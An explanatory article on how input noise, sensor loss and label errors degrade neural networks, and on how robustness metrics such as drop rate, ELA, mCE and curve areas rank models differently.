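# How noise, sensor faults and wrong labels degrade neural networks, and how the loss is measured

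## What kinds of noise reach a neural network, and how is the amount stated?

A neural network is a computer program that turns a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in the picture. It does this through layers of simple arithmetic with many adjustable constants, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the right answers on a large set of examples. A working network's inputs come from cameras, microphones and other instruments, and they are never perfectly clean. *Noise robustness*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, defines the term as a system's ability to keep acceptable performance when noise, interference or statistical uncertainty corrupts its inputs. Whether a network has this ability depends on the kind and amount of noise.

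### Training, testing and accuracy

Most such networks learn from pairs. Diochnos explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) that each pair joins an instance (the input) to a label (the right answer). In classification, the labels are categories, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, and the trained network is called a classifier. In regression, the labels are real numbers, such as a temperature that the network has to work out from other weather readings, and the trained network is called a regressor. The numbers that make up an input, one per pixel or per measurement, are its features.

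The experimenter uses some pairs of inputs and labels, the training data, to set the network's weights, and holds back others, the test data, to measure how well it handles new inputs. Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the output matches the label. For example, *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) reports 97.9% accuracy for a classifier tested on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. For a regressor, the usual score is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between output and label.

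Clean performance is the score with no noise added. *Noisy Data in Data Mining*, a guide by the research group SCI2S, points out that nobody knows how much noise a real dataset already contains. Experimenters therefore treat the original data as noise-free and count only the noise they add.

### Where and when noise enters

Noise can enter through the inputs or the labels, either during training or later, when someone tests or uses the network.

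The most familiar case is noise in the inputs a network receives during use, such as the grainy pictures a phone camera takes at dusk. The weights no longer change at this stage, so the network processes noisy inputs the same way as clean ones. *Deep Learning-Based Detection of Electrical Faults and Power Quality Disturbances* (2026) simulated this for aerospace power systems by adding noise only to the test data. Accuracy fell from 96.93% at the mildest noise level to 71.26% at the strongest.

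If a thermometer with a loose cable logs erratic temperatures for a year and the log becomes training data, the noise affects the network's weights, and the damage can remain after the cable is repaired. Researchers also add noise to training inputs on purpose, sometimes in extreme amounts. One experiment in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) trained networks on MNIST digits with a replacement probability of 97% and then examined their outputs on clean digits.

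Training data can contain wrong labels. For example, someone sorting photographs might label a cat "dog", and the network then trains towards the wrong answer. Diochnos lists human error, ambiguous cases, faulty annotation pipelines and failed sensors among the causes.

A wrong label in the test data distorts the network's score but not its output, because the network isn't given the labels during testing. A correct answer can therefore be marked wrong. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, checked a standard benchmark of 400,000 scanned documents and found about 10.5% of the labels wrong. Yet the best reported error rate on that benchmark is 1.2%. If the test pages are about as badly labelled as the rest, the leading model must have given the wrong category on most of the mislabelled pages and been marked correct. Diochnos calls a classifier's error rate against the truth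 its risk, and its error rate against labels that may be faulty its disagreement rate. Bad labels also spread from one dataset to another. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports that several test sets derived from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, have label error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times that of ImageNet itself.

An experimenter has to choose a combination of these cases. According to SCI2S, experimenters studying label noise usually train on a noisy copy of the data and test on the original. For input noise, they may test on noisy or clean data, depending on the research question.

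### The main kinds of input noise

Researchers usually add noise to clean data themselves so that they know how much is present. *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) gives the formulas below for Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, where x is a pixel value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). These formulas follow the image tests in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019).

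Additive Gaussian noise is the commonest model:

x′ = x + ε, where ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Each pixel gets an independent random draw. This noise can appear in photographs taken in low light. Pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, so the program clips any result outside that range to the nearest limit. Clipping makes the actual disturbance smaller than you would expect from σ. On a black pixel, for example, half of all draws are negative and have no effect.

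Multiplicative noise, or speckle, is proportional to the value it disturbs, so a value of 0 stays at 0. *HOLE* (2025) gives the form x′ = x + x·ε, with ε again normally distributed around zero.

Shot noise, or Poisson noise, occurs because light arrives in separate photons. The simulation draws a whole number k from a Poisson distribution with mean c·x and sets x′ = k/c, which has variance x/c. The constant c represents the amount of light, so a smaller c means stronger noise. With c = 60, a pixel of brightness 0.6 has an expected count of 36 and a standard deviation of 6 counts, or 0.1 on the pixel scale. A darker pixel of 0.15 has an expected count of 9 and a standard deviation of 3, or 0.05. The brighter pixel therefore has more noise in absolute terms but less relative to its value (17% against 33%). A black pixel stays black however small c becomes, which is why Cohen and Gilmore found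 that objects on a black background remained recognisable even at the strongest shot noise they tried.

Impulse noise, also called salt-and-pepper noise, sets each pixel to 0 with probability c/2, to 1 with probability c/2, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Dead pixels and bit errors produce this pattern. *The Neuromorphic Supremacy* (2026) uses the name "salt and pepper" for a different procedure, which inverts the chosen pixels. In an image with only black and white pixels, inversion changes every chosen pixel, while the first procedure changes only about half of them because a black pixel is as likely to be set to black as to white. The same stated percentage therefore changes roughly twice as many pixels under inversion.

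A network takes a fixed number of inputs, so missing values need a replacement, commonly zero. *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) tests sensor loss by setting k of the C sensor channels to zero, for k from 0 to 7, and averaging the score over random choices of the lost channels. Zero can also be a real reading, in which case the network cannot distinguish a failed sensor from a working one that reads zero unless another input marks the missing values. The paper tests additive noise separately, because a network that performs well with lost channels may not perform well with noisy ones.

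Occlusion hides part of the scene. *The Neuromorphic Supremacy* takes another image from the test set, shrinks it to between 20% and 80% of the target image's size, pastes it over a randomly chosen corner and restores the original brightness range. If "percent of image size" refers to width and height rather than area, a 40% mask covers only 16% of the image.

A label flip replaces an example's label with that of a different class. The label noise rate is the fraction of training examples whose label is wrong.

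### Scales for the amount of noise

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 visibly disturbs a pixel between 0 and 1 but is negligible for an air pressure in the hundreds. Levene and Harris therefore scale noise to each feature's spread. They multiply the noise level σ by the feature's standard deviation before drawing the noise, and raise σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They also state the probability that a given value receives any noise. SCI2S describes another convention, which fixes the standard deviation of the noise at one fifth of the feature's range and varies only the percentage of values that receive it. Under that scheme, "twenty percent noise" refers to the share of values altered, not the size of the errors.

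Engineers prefer the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. Vianna, Machado and Santos (2026), in *Time-Window Noise2Noise*, take power to mean variance:

SNR = variance of the clean signal / variance of the noise.

In decibels (dB), this ratio is 10 log₁₀ SNR. At 0 dB, the signal and noise are equally strong. Each additional 10 dB means one tenth of the noise power for the same signal, and doubling the noise's standard deviation lowers the SNR by about 6 dB. To reach a chosen SNR, Vianna and colleagues add noise with a standard deviation of √(signal variance / SNR).

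The noise-to-signal ratio (NSR) is the inverse of the signal-to-noise ratio, so a larger value means more noise. It may compare powers or amplitudes, and an amplitude ratio is the square root of the corresponding power ratio. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), common in work on images, uses the square of the largest possible pixel value instead of the signal's variance, and divides it by the mean squared change per pixel.

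Take an image whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Leaving clipping aside, the scales give these figures:

| Scale | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noise relative to the spread (amplitude NSR) | 0.1 / 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Power SNR | 0.25² / 0.1² | 6.25 |
| Power SNR in decibels | 10 log₁₀ 6.25 | about 8 dB |
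| Power NSR | 0.1² / 0.25² | 0.16 |
| PSNR | 10 log₁₀ (1² / 0.1²) | 20 dB |

The gap between 8 dB and 20 dB comes only from the choice of reference. Even plain SNR varies with how signal power is defined. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Largest Lyapunov Exponents* (2025), a paper on chaotic time series, computes signal power from the sum of the squared values, so the signal's mean contributes to its power. If the image above has a mean of 0.5, its mean square is 0.5² + 0.25² = 0.3125, and the SNR rises to 31.25, or about 15 dB, although the image and the noise are unchanged. Two SNRs are comparable only if they use the same definition of power.

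How to read a reported SNR also depends on what the experimenter holds constant. In the work on chaotic series, every series received noise of the same standard deviation, so the SNR varied between series and the reported figure is an average. In *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, the program rescales the noise in each window of the recording to reach the target SNR, so quiet windows get less noise than loud ones.

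How SNR changes with signal strength depends on the type of noise. Additive noise stays the same size, so a stronger signal has a better SNR. Purely multiplicative noise grows in proportion to the signal, so the SNR stays constant, as *Fundamental aspects of noise in analog-hardware neural networks* (2019) derives for networks built from physical components. Shot noise falls in between. For a single pixel, the power SNR is x² divided by x/c, or c·x, which rises in proportion to brightness.

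The natural measure of impulse noise, missing values and occlusion is the fraction of pixels, values or area lost. PSNR can put this damage on the same scale as Gaussian noise, but it doesn't distinguish between types of damage. In the example image, which has a mean of 0.5, impulse noise on only 3.2% of the pixels produces the same mean squared change as the Gaussian noise, 0.01, and so the same PSNR, 20 dB. The Gaussian noise adds a faint grain everywhere, while the impulse noise scatters black and white dots and leaves the other pixels unchanged. The two images may not be equally hard for a network to process.

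The last scale is the severity step, a number from 1 to 5 that a benchmark defines for itself. The table gives the noise steps for ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark of artificially corrupted photographs, as Cohen and Gilmore list them. The SNR column is for an image with the spread of 0.25 used above, before clipping.

| Severity | Gaussian: standard deviation | Power SNR | Shot: c | Impulse: pixels replaced |
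|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 9.9 dB | 60 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 6.4 dB | 25 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 2.9 dB | 12 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.26 | −0.3 dB | 5 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.38 | −3.6 dB | 3 | 27% |

The steps are uneven and differ between benchmarks. In CIFAR-10-C, a related benchmark with much smaller images, the standard deviation of Gaussian noise ranges only from 0.04 to 0.10. A standard deviation of 0.10 is therefore the most severe step there, but it falls between the two mildest steps in ImageNet-C.

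### Random noise and attackers

All these models describe accidents. An attacker who wants a particular mistake can choose the disturbance, and that leads to a different measure of robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the two side by side for a classifier f and test pairs (x, y). Corruption robustness is

E over corruptions c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ],

the probability of a correct answer on a corrupted input, averaged over a set of corruptions according to how often each occurs in the world. Adversarial robustness is often

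min over ‖δ‖ < b [ P( f(x + δ) = y ) ],

the probability of a correct answer under the worst disturbance δ whose size stays below a small budget b. The subject from here on is the first of these, average-case robustness to random or accidental noise.

Suppose that a classifier's decision depends on a weighted sum of 784 pixel values, with each weight either +1 or −1. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on every pixel largely cancels out, and typically shifts the sum by about 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. An attacker who moves every pixel by 0.1 in the harmful direction shifts the sum by 78.4, or 28 times as far. A classifier can therefore do well against random noise and still fail against a deliberate change of similar size per pixel. Diochnos makes a similar distinction for training data, separating noise from poisoning attacks, in which someone tampers with the examples on purpose.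 However, some of the theoretical noise models in that chapter also allow an adversary to choose which labels are wrong.

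## How is a loss of performance under noise turned into a score?

Suppose model A classifies 95% of a set of test images correctly when they are clean and 70% when they are noisy. On the same images, model B falls from 70% to 63%. Model A is more accurate on both clean and noisy images, but its accuracy also falls more. Which model counts as more robust depends on the formula that combines the two accuracies. In the formulas below, A0 is clean accuracy and Ax is accuracy at noise level x.

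### Points lost and shares lost

The absolute drop is A0 − Ax, in percentage points. It is 25 points for A and 7 for B, or 250 and 70 additional errors per 1,000 images. The drop is easy to interpret, but it can understate the effect of noise on a weak model, because a model that starts at 20% can't drop by more than 20 points. Drops are also hard to compare between tasks that use different scores, such as accuracy for classification and overlap with a reference text for translation.

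The performance drop rate divides the drop by the clean score:

performance drop rate = (A0 − Ax) / A0.

The drop rate is 25/95 = 26.3% for A and 7/70 = 10% for B, so B looks much more robust. Retained performance, Ax/A0, is 73.7% for A and 90% for B. The two scores always sum to 100%, so they rank models the same way.

Benchmarks for vehicle sensors use retained performance under several names. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, call it relative performance under corruption. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) applies the same ratio to systems that combine cameras with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Robo3D*, a benchmark for LiDAR alone, call it the resilience rate. All three average the noisy scores before dividing. For one type of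 corruption at Robo3D's three severities, the formula is

resilience rate = (A1 + A2 + A3) / (3 × A0),

and the mean resilience rate averages this over eight types of corruption. If model A scored 85%, 70% and 55% at the three severities, its resilience rate would be 210/285, or 73.7%. A model with the same clean accuracy and noisy scores of 71%, 70% and 69% would get the same result, although it behaves quite differently as the noise grows.

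Dividing by clean performance can also make a model look more robust when its loss has not changed. Michaelis and colleagues tested the object detector Faster R-CNN with image-processing networks of different sizes. They scored it by average precision, which reflects both how many objects the detector finds and how many of its detections are right. On corrupted images, the score fell from 36.3 to 18.2 with a small network and from 41.3 to 23.4 with the largest. Both versions lost about 18 points, but retained performance rose from 50.2% to 56.6%, almost entirely because the clean score was higher. They therefore ask every entrant to their benchmark to report the clean score, the mean corrupted score and the ratio of corrupted to clean, and they rank entrants by the mean corrupted score.

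The ranking of two models can depend on whether the score is based on accuracy or error. Suppose noise lowers one model's accuracy from 99% to 98% and another's from 60% to 57%. The first model looks more robust by accuracy, with a drop rate of about 1% compared with 5% for the second. It looks much less robust by error, because its error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, while the second model's rises by only 7.5%, from 40% to 43%.

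### Where the name "performance drop rate" comes from

The formula is older than the name. Sáez, Luengo and Herrera call it relative loss of accuracy in *Evaluating the classifier behavior with noisy data considering performance and robustness* (2015) and cite their 2011 conference paper for it.

The newer name, *Performance Drop Rate*, appears to come from research on large language models, the networks behind text chatbots. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced it as "a unified metric" in *PromptRobust*, first released in June 2023 as PromptBench. They measured how much worse language models did after changes to their instructions, such as typing errors and substituted words. The tasks had different scores and different clean results, so the raw drops weren't comparable. Their tests searched for harmful changes, so the results are closer to a worst case than to the effect of random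 noise, but the formula works for either.

*A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023), from the following month, calls the drop rate "a new unified metric" and credits another paper with it. *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (2024) also says it introduces the performance drop rate, using the same formula, but it appeared eight months after PromptBench. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) still uses the name and applies the rate to ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a generated text matches a reference text.

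### Gains that offset losses

Noise sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one, and the drop rate measures such gains poorly. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, point out that a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives a drop rate of 87.5%, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives −700%. A few large gains can therefore outweigh many losses in an average. The drop rate is also undefined for any gain from a clean score of zero. This mainly matters when researchers average the drop rates of single questions, whose clean scores are often zero. Leaving out the undefined cases removes those gains from the average but keeps the losses.

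As an alternative, Ackerman and colleagues propose Cohen's h, a standard statistical measure of the difference between two proportions. With both scores written as fractions between 0 and 1,

h = 2 arcsin √Ax − 2 arcsin √A0.

Swapping the two scores changes only the sign, and the formula works when the clean score is zero. Model A gets −0.71 and model B −0.15. By the usual rules of thumb (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large), A's loss is medium and B's is less than small. The scale is less intuitive, though, because a five-point fall gives an h of −0.19 from 95% to 90% but only −0.10 from 55% to 50%.

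A formula that compares only the total number of correct answers can hide changes in both directions. Suppose model B classifies 70 of 100 clean test images correctly, and noise makes it fail on 10 of those but succeed on 3 of the 30 it had wrong. The total is now 63, so retained performance is 90%, but only 60 of the original 70 answers stayed correct, or 85.7%. *Noisy Learning for Neural ODEs Acts as a Robustness Locus Widening* (2022) proposes this second figure as a better measure for simulated corruptions. Its premise is that a model that misclassifies a clean image should also misclassify the corrupted copy, so a correct answer on the copy shouldn't count in the model's favour.

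Noise can improve some answers while making others worse. Ackerman and colleagues gave language models questions with harmless changes, such as different capital letters, typing errors or a new wording. On a set of factual questions, Llama3-Instruct's accuracy fell from 37% to 33%. They divided h by π to put it on a scale from −1 to 1. The average change per question was −0.04, but the average size of the change, ignoring its direction, was 0.15, which means that many answers improved while others got worse. The share of correct answers that stay correct is useful for measuring how stable a model is, but measuring accuracy under noise also requires counting the wrong answers that become correct.

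### The coin-tossing classifier and the equalized loss

Sáez and colleagues make a broader argument against the drop rate. A classifier that guesses at random between two equally common classes has an accuracy of 50% at every noise level, so its drop rate is zero, the same as that of a perfectly robust model. A good classifier that loses even a fraction of a point of accuracy scores worse.

Real models can show a milder form of the same problem. A model that has learned little from its training data may lose little performance when the data become noisy, because it made little use of them. A low score also has less room to fall and more room to rise. A model with 100% accuracy on clean data cannot improve under noise, but a very poor one may improve by chance and get a negative drop rate, which looks like outstanding robustness. Finally, every model has a drop rate of zero on the original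 data, even though those data may already contain errors that affect some models more than others.

These objections count against using the drop rate to choose a model, but they don't show that it measures the wrong thing. Noise has no effect on the accuracy of a classifier that guesses by coin toss, so its drop rate should be zero. Sáez and colleagues also distinguish robustness, which means a small loss under noise, from good behaviour with noisy data, which also requires good performance on clean data.

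One older measure does use an outside standard. Sáez and colleagues take it from a 1994 paper by Kharin and Zhuk:

(Ex − E) / E,

where Ex is the model's error rate at noise level x and E is the error rate of the Bayes-optimal classifier on clean data. This ideal classifier knows the true probability of every class for every input and always picks the likeliest, so no other classifier can have a lower expected error. If its error were 4%, model A would score (30 − 4)/4 = 6.5 and model B (37 − 4)/4 = 8.25, with lower values better. If it were 2%, the scores would be 14 and 17.5. The true probabilities are almost never known for real data, so neither is E. And because E is the same for every model on a given data set, the ranking depends only on the error under noise. Anyone could get the same ranking without knowing E at all.

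Sáez and colleagues replace the unknown ideal with a perfect classifier, one with 100% accuracy. Their Equalized Loss of Accuracy (ELA), with accuracies in percent, is

ELA = (100 − Ax) / A0.

A lower score is better. Model A gets 30/95 = 0.316 and model B gets 37/70 = 0.529, so A now looks better. The coin-tossing classifier gets 50/50 = 1, which is no longer a good score.

They compared ELA with the drop rate on 32 data sets, using two kinds of classifier that are not neural networks. C4.5 builds a decision tree and prunes branches that may reflect errors in the data. A support vector machine (SVM) separates classes by a boundary that depends on the training examples closest to it, so a few wrong labels can shift that boundary. They randomly changed exactly 10% of the training labels to another class. They measured accuracy with five runs of five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth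 of the data in turn serves as the test set.

| Result | C4.5 | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy, original labels | 81.28% | 82.24% |
| Mean accuracy, 10% of training labels changed | 80.37% | 78.50% |
| Mean drop rate | 0.0115 | 0.0457 |
| Mean ELA | 0.2777 | 0.3117 |
| Data sets won by drop rate | 23 | 9 |
| Data sets won by ELA | 16 | 16 |

C4.5 has the better average on both scores, but the scores rank the two classifiers differently on 13 of the 32 data sets. The clearest case is a set of vowel sounds, where changing the labels lowered the SVM's accuracy from 99.33% to 87.11% and C4.5's from 78.59% to 74.91%. C4.5 has the better drop rate (0.047 against 0.123), but the SVM has the better ELA (0.130 against 0.319). The SVM is still 12 points more accurate after the change, so the drop rate would be a poor reason to choose C4.5 for that task.

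Sáez and colleagues conclude that ELA overcomes the drop rate's shortcomings. But their results also suggest the simpler solution of comparing the classifiers' accuracies under noise directly. On all 32 data sets, this would have picked the same classifier as ELA.

ELA can also hide what it combines. As the researchers show, it is a sum of two parts:

ELA = (A0 − Ax)/A0 + (100 − A0)/A0.

The first part is the drop rate. The second depends only on clean accuracy, so it is present even without added noise. The parts are 0.263 and 0.053 for model A, and 0.100 and 0.429 for model B. About four fifths of B's apparently poor result under noise therefore comes from its errors on clean images. The sum can also be the same for models with different drop rates. A model that falls from 80% to 74.7% has the same ELA as model A, 0.316, though its drop rate is only 6.6% and it is almost five points more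 accurate under noise.

ELA can even rank a model higher than one that is more accurate under noise. Suppose model C falls from 98% to 60% and model D from 62% to 61%. C's ELA is 40/98 = 0.41 and D's is 39/62 = 0.63. C gets the better (lower) score, although D is slightly more accurate under noise and barely changed. C may still be the better choice if most inputs are clean, but ELA doesn't account for how often noise occurs.

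### Comparing a model with a reference model

Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog often hides the object in a photograph, while a change of brightness usually doesn't. To allow for this, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of a reference model on the same corrupted images. Their reference for ImageNet-C is AlexNet, an early image classifier. For corruption type c, with error rates added up over the five severities s, the corruption error is

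CE = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_ref(s, c).

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the corruption errors for the 15 types of corruption. Papers often multiply it by 100, so a reported mCE of 80 means 0.80.

Suppose noise at a single severity raises a reference model's error from 40% to 60% on the images used for models A and B. A's corruption error is 30/60 = 0.50 and B's is 37/60 = 0.62. Both scores have the same denominator, so A must score better because it makes fewer errors under noise.

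With several types of corruption, the choice of reference model also affects the ranking. Suppose the reference model has an error of 30% on an easy corruption and 90% on a hard one. A model with errors of 15% and 81% has corruption errors of 0.50 and 0.90, and an mCE of 0.70. A second model with errors of 24% and 63% has corruption errors of 0.80 and 0.70, and an mCE of 0.75. The first model has the better mCE but the higher average error, 48% against 43.5%, because a percentage point of error counts three times as much on the easy corruption, where the reference model's error is a third as large. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any reference model will do, even one that is always wrong. The mCE would then equal the average error, and the second model would rank first.

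mCE scores from different benchmarks therefore can't be compared with each other. Kong and colleagues use one reference model for detecting objects and another for labelling the points in a LiDAR scan. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images, uses a different reference model for each of its two sets of questions.

Corruption error doesn't separate the damage done by noise from errors that were there already. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore add a second score, which subtracts each model's clean error first:

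relative CE = Σ (E(s, c) − E_clean) / Σ (E_ref(s, c) − E_ref,clean).

In the example, the reference model loses 20 points. Model A's relative CE is 25/20 = 1.25 and model B's is 7/20 = 0.35, so the models' order reverses. The two measures also disagree in practice. On ImageNet-C, mCE improved from AlexNet to the later ResNets, but relative mCE did not.

An mCE below one means that a model makes fewer errors on corrupted images than the reference model, which may be due entirely to good performance on clean images. The model can still lose more to noise. Model A has an mCE of 0.50 but loses 25 points to noise, while the reference model loses only 20. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, nevertheless say that a model with an mCE below one is more robust than the reference, and a model with an mCE above one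 is less robust. Relative CE compares the losses themselves, but at any one noise level it ranks models in the same order as the absolute drop, so it also gives the coin-tossing classifier a perfect score of zero.

### Dividing by what the image contributes

A classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 50% on a test with two equally common classes does no better than random guessing, yet its drop rate is only 47%. This is because the drop rate measures the loss against a score of zero, and a model that ignores its input can score well above zero.

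Saxena and colleagues measure this starting point directly. They test vision-language models, which take an image and a written question, and then repeat the test with the images removed. A model can often answer some of the questions from the wording and its general knowledge. The difference between the two scores is what the image contributes, which the researchers call visual gain. They divide the drop by it:

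relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without the image).

A score of 100% means the corruption has removed all the benefit of having the image. Above 100%, the model would do better without the image. Despite the similar name, this score is unrelated to relative CE and doesn't use a reference model.

To apply it to models A and B, suppose that each test image comes with a question and that, without the images, A answers 45% correctly and B 60%. The images then add 50 points to A's accuracy and 10 to B's. Noise removes 25/50, or 50%, of A's gain and 7/10, or 70%, of B's. B has the smaller drop and the better drop rate, but it loses a larger share of what it gained from the images. If B had scored 45% without images, its loss would have been 7/25, or 28%, and it would again have looked better than A.

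This score is less informative when the image contributes little to the model's answers. Saxena and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, has a mean relative corruption error of −6.8% on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many academic subjects, meaning that it did better on average with corrupted images. They take this as confirmation that the model makes minimal use of images for reasoning tasks.

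The average gain was 6.8% of the 7.1 points that the image contributed to the model's clean accuracy of 31.5%. That is only about half a point, or fewer than three of the test's 532 questions. A different random sample of 532 questions would typically shift an accuracy near 31.5% by about two points. On MMBench, whose questions depend more on the image, the image contributed 48.2 points to the same model's accuracy, so the same half-point gain would have given a score of −1%.

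The highest scores have the same problem. Two severe corruptions gave the model relative corruption errors above 100% on MMMU-Pro, and Saxena and colleagues call them "truly adversarial". But the model's largest drop in any test on those questions was 7.4 points, only 0.3 points more than the image contributed, so the result "worse than no image" depends on one or two questions. The image's small contribution is good evidence that the model relied little on images for these questions, and the scores derived from it, −6.8% and just over 100%, add almost nothing. The researchers checked that the contribution exceeded 7 points for every model, which makes it possible to divide by it but doesn't ensure a precise score.

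Any score that involves division can fail this way. Relative CE becomes unstable when the reference model loses very little performance. If the reference model's error rose from 40% to only 42%, model A's relative CE would jump from 1.25 to 12.5 and model B's from 0.35 to 3.5. The performance drop rate becomes unstable when clean performance is low. Zhu and colleagues gave the language model Vicuna altered instructions that had harmed another model. In one comparison, the average drop rate was −1.39, as if the changes had more than doubled Vicuna's performance, with a standard deviation of 5.67. No drop rate can exceed 1, so a spread that wide means that some individual values were below −6. Because scores can't exceed 100%, the clean scores in those cases must have been under about 14%. The average therefore reflects a few cases in which Vicuna was already failing more than it reflects the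 effect of the changes.

### Choosing a score

Which score to use depends on what the reader has to decide. The table uses models A and B, with the same reference model and assumed scores without images as above.

| Practical question | Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How accurate will the model be at this noise level? | Noisy accuracy | 70% | 63% |
| How many more errors will noise cause? | Absolute drop | 25 points | 7 points |
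| What share of clean performance will noise remove? | Performance drop rate | 26.3% | 10% |
| Does the model make fewer errors under noise than an established one? | CE | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Does it lose less to noise than an established one? | Relative CE | 1.25 | 0.35 |
| How much of the image's contribution does noise cancel? | Drop divided by contribution | 50% | 70% |

The drop rate is most useful for comparing tasks with different scores, as long as the clean scores are well above chance. Noisy accuracy is better for choosing between models on one task. The table omits ELA and the measure based on the Bayes-optimal classifier because noisy accuracy already serves the purpose of each. Whichever score a paper uses, it should also report the clean and noisy accuracies, because readers can calculate most of the other scores from them.

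Someone choosing a model for actual use also needs an estimate of how often noise will occur. If a fraction p of the inputs is noisy, at one noise level, the expected accuracy is

(1 − p) × A0 + p × Ax.

Model A beats model B for every value of p, despite its larger drop. The choice between models C and D does depend on p. Under noise, C's accuracy fell from 98% to 60% and D's from 62% to 61%. If half the inputs were noisy, C would be right 79% of the time and D 61.5%. D is the better choice only when more than about 97% of the inputs are noisy.

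## How can a whole curve of performance against noise be summarised?

The noise level usually varies while a network is in use, and accuracy at one level is a poor guide to accuracy at another. A robustness curve plots performance or error across the whole range of noise levels. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed the name for curves that measure the effect of disturbances chosen by an attacker. Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021), in *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*, advised evaluators at the US Department of Defense to draw such curves for random disturbances as well.

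Two models' curves can cross, so which model is better can depend on the noise level. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared four image classifiers trained to resist attacks. The one with the lowest error under the smallest disturbance (38%) had the highest error under the largest (92%). Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found similar reversals among other classifiers in *Adversarial Frontiers*. Random noise can also reverse a ranking. But a curve doesn't fit into a results table, so researchers usually reduce it to one or two numbers.

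### Two curves with the same average

Suppose models E and F sort images into ten equally common classes, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 10%. Both are 90% accurate on clean images. E loses 4 percentage points for every 0.1 of added noise and reaches 50% at noise level 1. F stays at 90% up to level 0.7, falls in a straight line to 10% at level 0.8, and stays there.

| | E | F |
|---|---|---|
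| Accuracy at noise level 0.6 | 66% | 90% |
| Accuracy at noise level 0.8 | 58% | 10% |
| Mean accuracy from 0 to 1 | 70% | 70% |
| Highest noise level with at least 80% accuracy | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Highest noise level with at least 55% accuracy | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Noise level halfway between clean accuracy and chance | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Both models have the same mean, although F is 24 points better at level 0.6 and no better than guessing at level 0.8. The other summaries distinguish the models, but which one appears more robust depends on the summary used.

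Real classifiers can also fail over a fairly narrow range of noise. In *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise*, Seidler and Abel (2025) gradually replaced photographs with Gaussian noise and found that image classifiers' accuracy fell from good to none around a critical noise level. They expected a sharper fall in larger models, by analogy with phase transitions in physics, and found that the width of the transition follows a power law in model size.

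### Area under the curve

The area under an accuracy curve, divided by the range of noise levels, is the mean accuracy over that range. Maurino (2026), in *Measuring the Sensitivity of Classification Models with the Error Sensitivity Profile*, also divides by clean performance:

normalised area = ∫ (A(x) − A0) dx / (A0 × x_max),

where A(x) is performance at noise level x, A0 is clean performance and x_max is the highest level tested. This is the average performance drop rate with its sign reversed. It is −0.22 for both E and F, a mean loss of 22% of clean accuracy.

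Maurino used the measure for errors in training data, corrupting 0% to 80% of the values in steps of 20 percentage points. He warns that it can hide local behaviour, so he adds the correlation between noise and performance, and a list of slopes. A new slope begins wherever the curve changes direction, for example from falling to rising or from flat to falling.

With measurements at every 0.2 of noise, this would show F's collapse, because F is exactly flat before and after it. But if a model scored 90%, 89%, 88%, 87%, 10% and 9% at the same six levels, its curve would never change direction. It would get a single slope of about −92 points per unit of noise, which would again hide the collapse between the fourth and fifth measurements.

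The area also depends on the range of noise levels. Up to level 0.5, the mean is 80% for E and 90% for F. In *Variance-Aware Noisy Training*, Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025) measured the area for networks on analog chips, which calculate with physical quantities such as voltage and so add noise inside the network. They used noise levels from 0.1 to 3.0, the range reported for such hardware. Because raw areas also depend on the difficulty of the task, they divided each one by the area under the best curve they could get by training a separate network for each noise level.

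A network trained for a noise level of 0.1 scored 37.9% on this scale, while one trained for 1.9 scored 84.7%. Yet the first would normally be the better choice for a chip whose noise stays near 0.1. Raising one setting of the researchers' own training method also kept increasing the area, even when accuracy fell at the chip's expected noise level. The researchers therefore added a second score for accuracy at that level and accepted only settings that did not reduce it.

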